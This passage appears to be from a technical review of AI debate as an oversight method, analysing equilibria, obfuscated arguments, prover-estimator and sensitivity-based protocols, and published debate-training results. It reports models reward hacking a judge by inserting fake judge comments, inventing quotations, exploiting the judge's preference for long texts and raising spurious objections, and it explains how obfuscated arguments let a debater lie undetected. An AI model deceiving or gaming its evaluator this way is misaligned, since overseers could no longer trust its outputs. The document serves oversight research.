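If the judge also learns, the game has three players, and the judge shares an interest with whichever debater is right. This makes pooling a problem again.

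Suppose two answers, X and Y, are equally likely to be right. One debater always argues for X and the other for Y. Both know the truth, but the judge can't check anything they say. Whatever rule the judge follows, the verdict depends only on the two arguments, so the debaters play the same zero-sum game whether X or Y is right. All equilibria of that game have the same value, so the judge picks X with the same probability v in both cases. The judge is therefore right with probability v/2 + (1 − v)/2 = 1/2, whatever v is. So adding a second debater doesn't improve on guessing if both can say the same things regardless of the truth.

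Debate can work only if the debater who is right can say something that the other can't. Even then, pooling is an equilibrium, since a judge who ignores evidence gives neither debater a reason to provide it. This equilibrium is as fragile as babbling in the binary erasure game when evidence takes no effort to provide or read. If providing and reading it both take effort, pooling can be stable, like the safe convention in the proof-and-reading game.

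The debate judge in Hammond and Adam-Day's code-checking experiment learned along with the debaters. The training experiments described below keep the judge fixed.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters can also argue about claims that are too complex for the judge to follow in full. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one that he thinks is false, Alice breaks that one down, and so on until the remaining subclaim is simple enough for a human to check. If the original claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false at every level, so Bob wins if he can always find a false one.

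Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that Bob may know that there is a flaw without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for at least one range, but not which. He picks one, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor.

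In an obfuscated argument, one debater, Alice, argues for a false claim, and her opponent, Bob, can't tell which of her subclaims is false. If one of ten subclaims is false in each of six rounds and Bob has to guess, he finds the flaw in one debate in a million on average. He therefore has almost nothing to learn from, and Alice loses almost nothing by lying. Barnes's obfuscated arguments emerged in experiments without anyone designing them.

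### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws an answer with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
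3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the main claim would then be true.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the computer's draw.

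Bob always loses what Alice gains. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each subclaim is true with probability 0.9. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high, so the obfuscated argument no longer gives her an advantage.

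Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, he can make it look false while being off by only 0.1 on each. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires stability, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The value of ρ is 10 for a claim that needs all ten subclaims, and 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the votes agree. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice gains when Bob's error finally shows outweighs her earlier losses. The paper's first version defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

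With ρ = 4 and a depth of three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 per debate on average, whatever Bob does. For any given Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to her share of right answers divided by 256, plus a small error term. Alice's payoff can therefore show whether training has worked. If she earns 0.0035 per debate against that Bob, she must be right about 90% of the time. A high payoff against a badly trained Bob is not evidence that her answers are right.

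The paper recommends several training updates for Bob for each of Alice's, because its guarantee covers Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. In a zero-sum game, unlike the erasure game, a slow learner facing a fast one acts like a leader.

To guarantee that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions in this example, the theorem requires that the conditions on her arguments hold for all but about 0.004% of questions and that neither player can gain more than about 0.00004 by deviating. The computation the theorem allows Bob also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round.

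### Checking one paper out of 66

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. Alice gives her answer, breaks the question into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answer must follow from what she says about them.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
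3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues with it.
4. At the last level, a human checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. In Li and colleagues' example, Alice is an AI research assistant who has to justify a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If there is no such majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so his chance of catching her is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

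With 99 papers, the numbers are as follows:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Misreported papers if there is no majority | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% |
| 75 | at least 26 | 35% |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% |
| 60 | at least 11 | 18% |
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% |

The sensitivity is one divided by the exact chance in the last column. With a limit of 4, Alice may report no fewer than 66 supporting papers. In the prime number example, her claim holds only if all ten ranges are free of factors, so its sensitivity is 10 and she loses at once.

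If the debate has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises this to 99%. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking every paper, every subclaim about each paper and so on would take 970,299 human judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible if humans can only answer questions one at a time. In this example, any such protocol needs at least 63 human judgments to be right 99% of the time.

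### Is a dominant strategy easier to learn?

A strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues show that honesty is dominant for both debaters. They also say that training toward such an equilibrium is "much more stable and tractable" than training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they give no evidence for this. Neither paper reports a training run with its protocol.

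The answer depends partly on the kind of dominance. A strictly dominant strategy does better than every alternative against every opponent, while a weakly dominant one never does worse but may tie. Alice's honesty is only weakly dominant, because if Bob always picks the first paper on her list, she can lie about the others and still win every time, as she would by being honest.

Bob's prescribed strategy, picking a paper at random, is not quite dominant in a single debate. If Alice lies about 17 of 66 papers, Bob wins 26% of the time by picking at random, but he wins every time if he knows which papers she lied about. Picking at random becomes nearly unbeatable only when the debaters repeat the debate often enough.

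Honesty also isn't dominant if the truth is too sensitive. Suppose the claim is true because 60 of the 99 papers support it. If Alice honestly reports 60, she exceeds the limit and loses. If she reports 66, she passes the check, and Bob has only a 6 in 66 chance of catching her in a single debate. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that Alice has an honest argument that stays within the limit.

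Weakly dominated strategies can survive learning, as a small model shows. Suppose a share x of Alices are honest and the rest lie about a quarter of the papers they report. A share y of Bobs pick papers at random, and the rest only ever pick papers that liars report correctly. An honest Alice always wins, and a liar loses to a random Bob a quarter of the time. The replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x) y/4, dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)/4.

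The share of honest Alices, x, and the share of Bobs who pick at random, y, both rise, while x(1 − y) stays constant. All Alices end up honest, so the share of Bobs who never catch anyone ends at the starting value of x(1 − y). If half of each population starts with the better strategy, a quarter of the Bobs still never catch anyone at the end. If 90% of Alices start out honest and only 10% of Bobs pick at random, that share is 81%.

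A strictly dominated strategy can't survive this way, because the strategy that dominates it always grows faster by at least some fixed rate. Here the advantage of picking at random is (1 − x)/4, which shrinks to zero as the liars disappear.

The model partly supports Li and colleagues' remark. Alice's incentive never reverses, so the debaters' strategies don't cycle as they do with the easily distracted judge. But her incentive to be honest is proportional to the share of Bobs who can catch her, and it shrinks from 1/4 to as little as 1/64 in a debate with three levels. If the effort of picking at random also lowers Bob's payoff by 0.02, doing so benefits him only while more than 8% of Alices lie. Once fewer do, careful Bobs disappear and the Alices who still lie remain.

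Bob doesn't need to learn his part, however. He only has to know how the answer depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. Where the argument has a clear structure, a program could calculate this and pick the subclaim, so Alice would face a fixed random audit. Honesty would then be strictly better than giving a wrong answer, because it would win every debate, while a wrong answer would lose at least one in 64.

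### What trained debaters learned

Published training runs use less formal debates, in which the debaters exchange ordinary text and a language model picks the winner. Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to succeed, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

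Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B that argued about questions on short stories, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Training compared pairs of speeches for the same side and moved the debater toward the one that made the judge more confident in that side, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

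When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against each other, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Accuracy did not rise when they trained a single "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent. Showing the judge two consultants' arguments for opposite answers closed most of the accuracy gap between a single consultant and debate, so hearing both sides provides much of the benefit, even without rebuttals. But training the consultants further did not improve accuracy in this setup either.

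Arnesen and colleagues expected more training to raise judge accuracy further, so their debaters had probably not reached an equilibrium. The arguments became stronger and more informative with training, though not always better written. In the paper's sample debate, a fully trained debater gets stuck repeating the same few words dozens of times.

The theory's prediction also depends on the form of the reward. If a debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1. If it is the logarithm of that confidence, their sum is highest when the judge is undecided, so both debaters gain from keeping the judge uncertain. The same incentive led a prover who moves first to hide the input in the erasure game. Arnesen and colleagues tried both rewards, and the debater trained on logarithms won 41% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.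 They chose between the rewards by win rate, which doesn't show whether the logarithmic reward left the judge less certain.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor and Bob's was the rest. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems itself. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in the last row of the table:

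| Training | Best accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | fell steadily |
| Alice and Bob in debate | 74.7% | stayed stable for much longer |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | no judge |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training. Alice on her own learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

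Part of the difference may be due to slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the debate stable, and only half of each training batch taught Alice to solve problems. This could delay the point at which Alice fools the judge, but it wouldn't explain the higher peak.

In the debates, Alice stopped impersonating others but still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the problem's wording, which rarely won him a majority of the votes. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, even though one version of his prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions. In another experiment, Alice's prompt instructed her to give wrong answers, but during training she began solving the problems instead because that was the easier way to win.

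When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones, and the judge, which favored long texts, sided with him on almost every problem. They think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. It is also what one would expect at equilibrium in a zero-sum game with a fixed judge, since verbosity was a winning strategy. Limiting critiques to 150 words changed the game, but it also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors in detail.

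Weakening the judge had a similar effect. When the judge had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words, without step-by-step reasoning, Bob could easily sway it, so he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although her replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

To look for convergence, Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycles. This suggests that learning had stalled, but not necessarily at an equilibrium. A better test would be to train a new Bob against a frozen Alice, as Anil and colleagues did with provers against frozen verifiers.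 Bob may not have been playing his best reply, because he became good at judging solutions when trained with the correct answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

Other results from 2026 are less favorable. Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar experiment, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say the model had nearly mastered the easier problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of several attempts, and found that critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little.

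The judge in these training runs was always a language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that results could be better with human judges. It also tests panels of judges, which might make a single judge's systematic errors harder to exploit.

### Does debate settle into defensive mixing?

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate is unstable for another reason. If Alice always gives the same kind of solution, Bob can prepare a critique of it, so she randomizes her solutions and he randomizes his critiques in response. The paper claims that this "defensive mixing" leads to linear regret, meaning that the debaters fall short of the best joint outcome by a fixed amount per round, however long they train.

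Debaters can randomize in this way, as with the easily distracted judge above. But the proof assumes that the agents keep mixing and that their actions differ in value, so it can't show that debate leads to mixing. It also measures a player's loss against the best action given what the opponent did. At the equilibrium with the distracted judge, Alice earns 0.675 on average, but would earn 0.825 if she knew Bob's action in advance. By this measure she loses 0.15 per round, although no strategy available to her would earn more than 0.675.

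This loss does not imply linear regret in a zero-sum game. Xie and colleagues define regret by the sum of all players' payoffs, which in such a debate is the same in every round, so the regret is zero however much the debaters mix. Mixing can lower the total payoff only if that total can vary, for example when several models work together on a problem and all gain from a right answer. Many of the systems that Xie and colleagues want to improve are like this, but models with the same goal have no reason to hedge against each other. Defensive mixing can lower the total payoff in games where interests partly conflict, but the proof doesn't show that trained debaters end up in that situation. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles and did not report how much their debaters randomized.

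Mixing can also keep a debater honest. If Bob always checked the same paper out of Alice's 66, she could report that one correctly and lie about the other 65.
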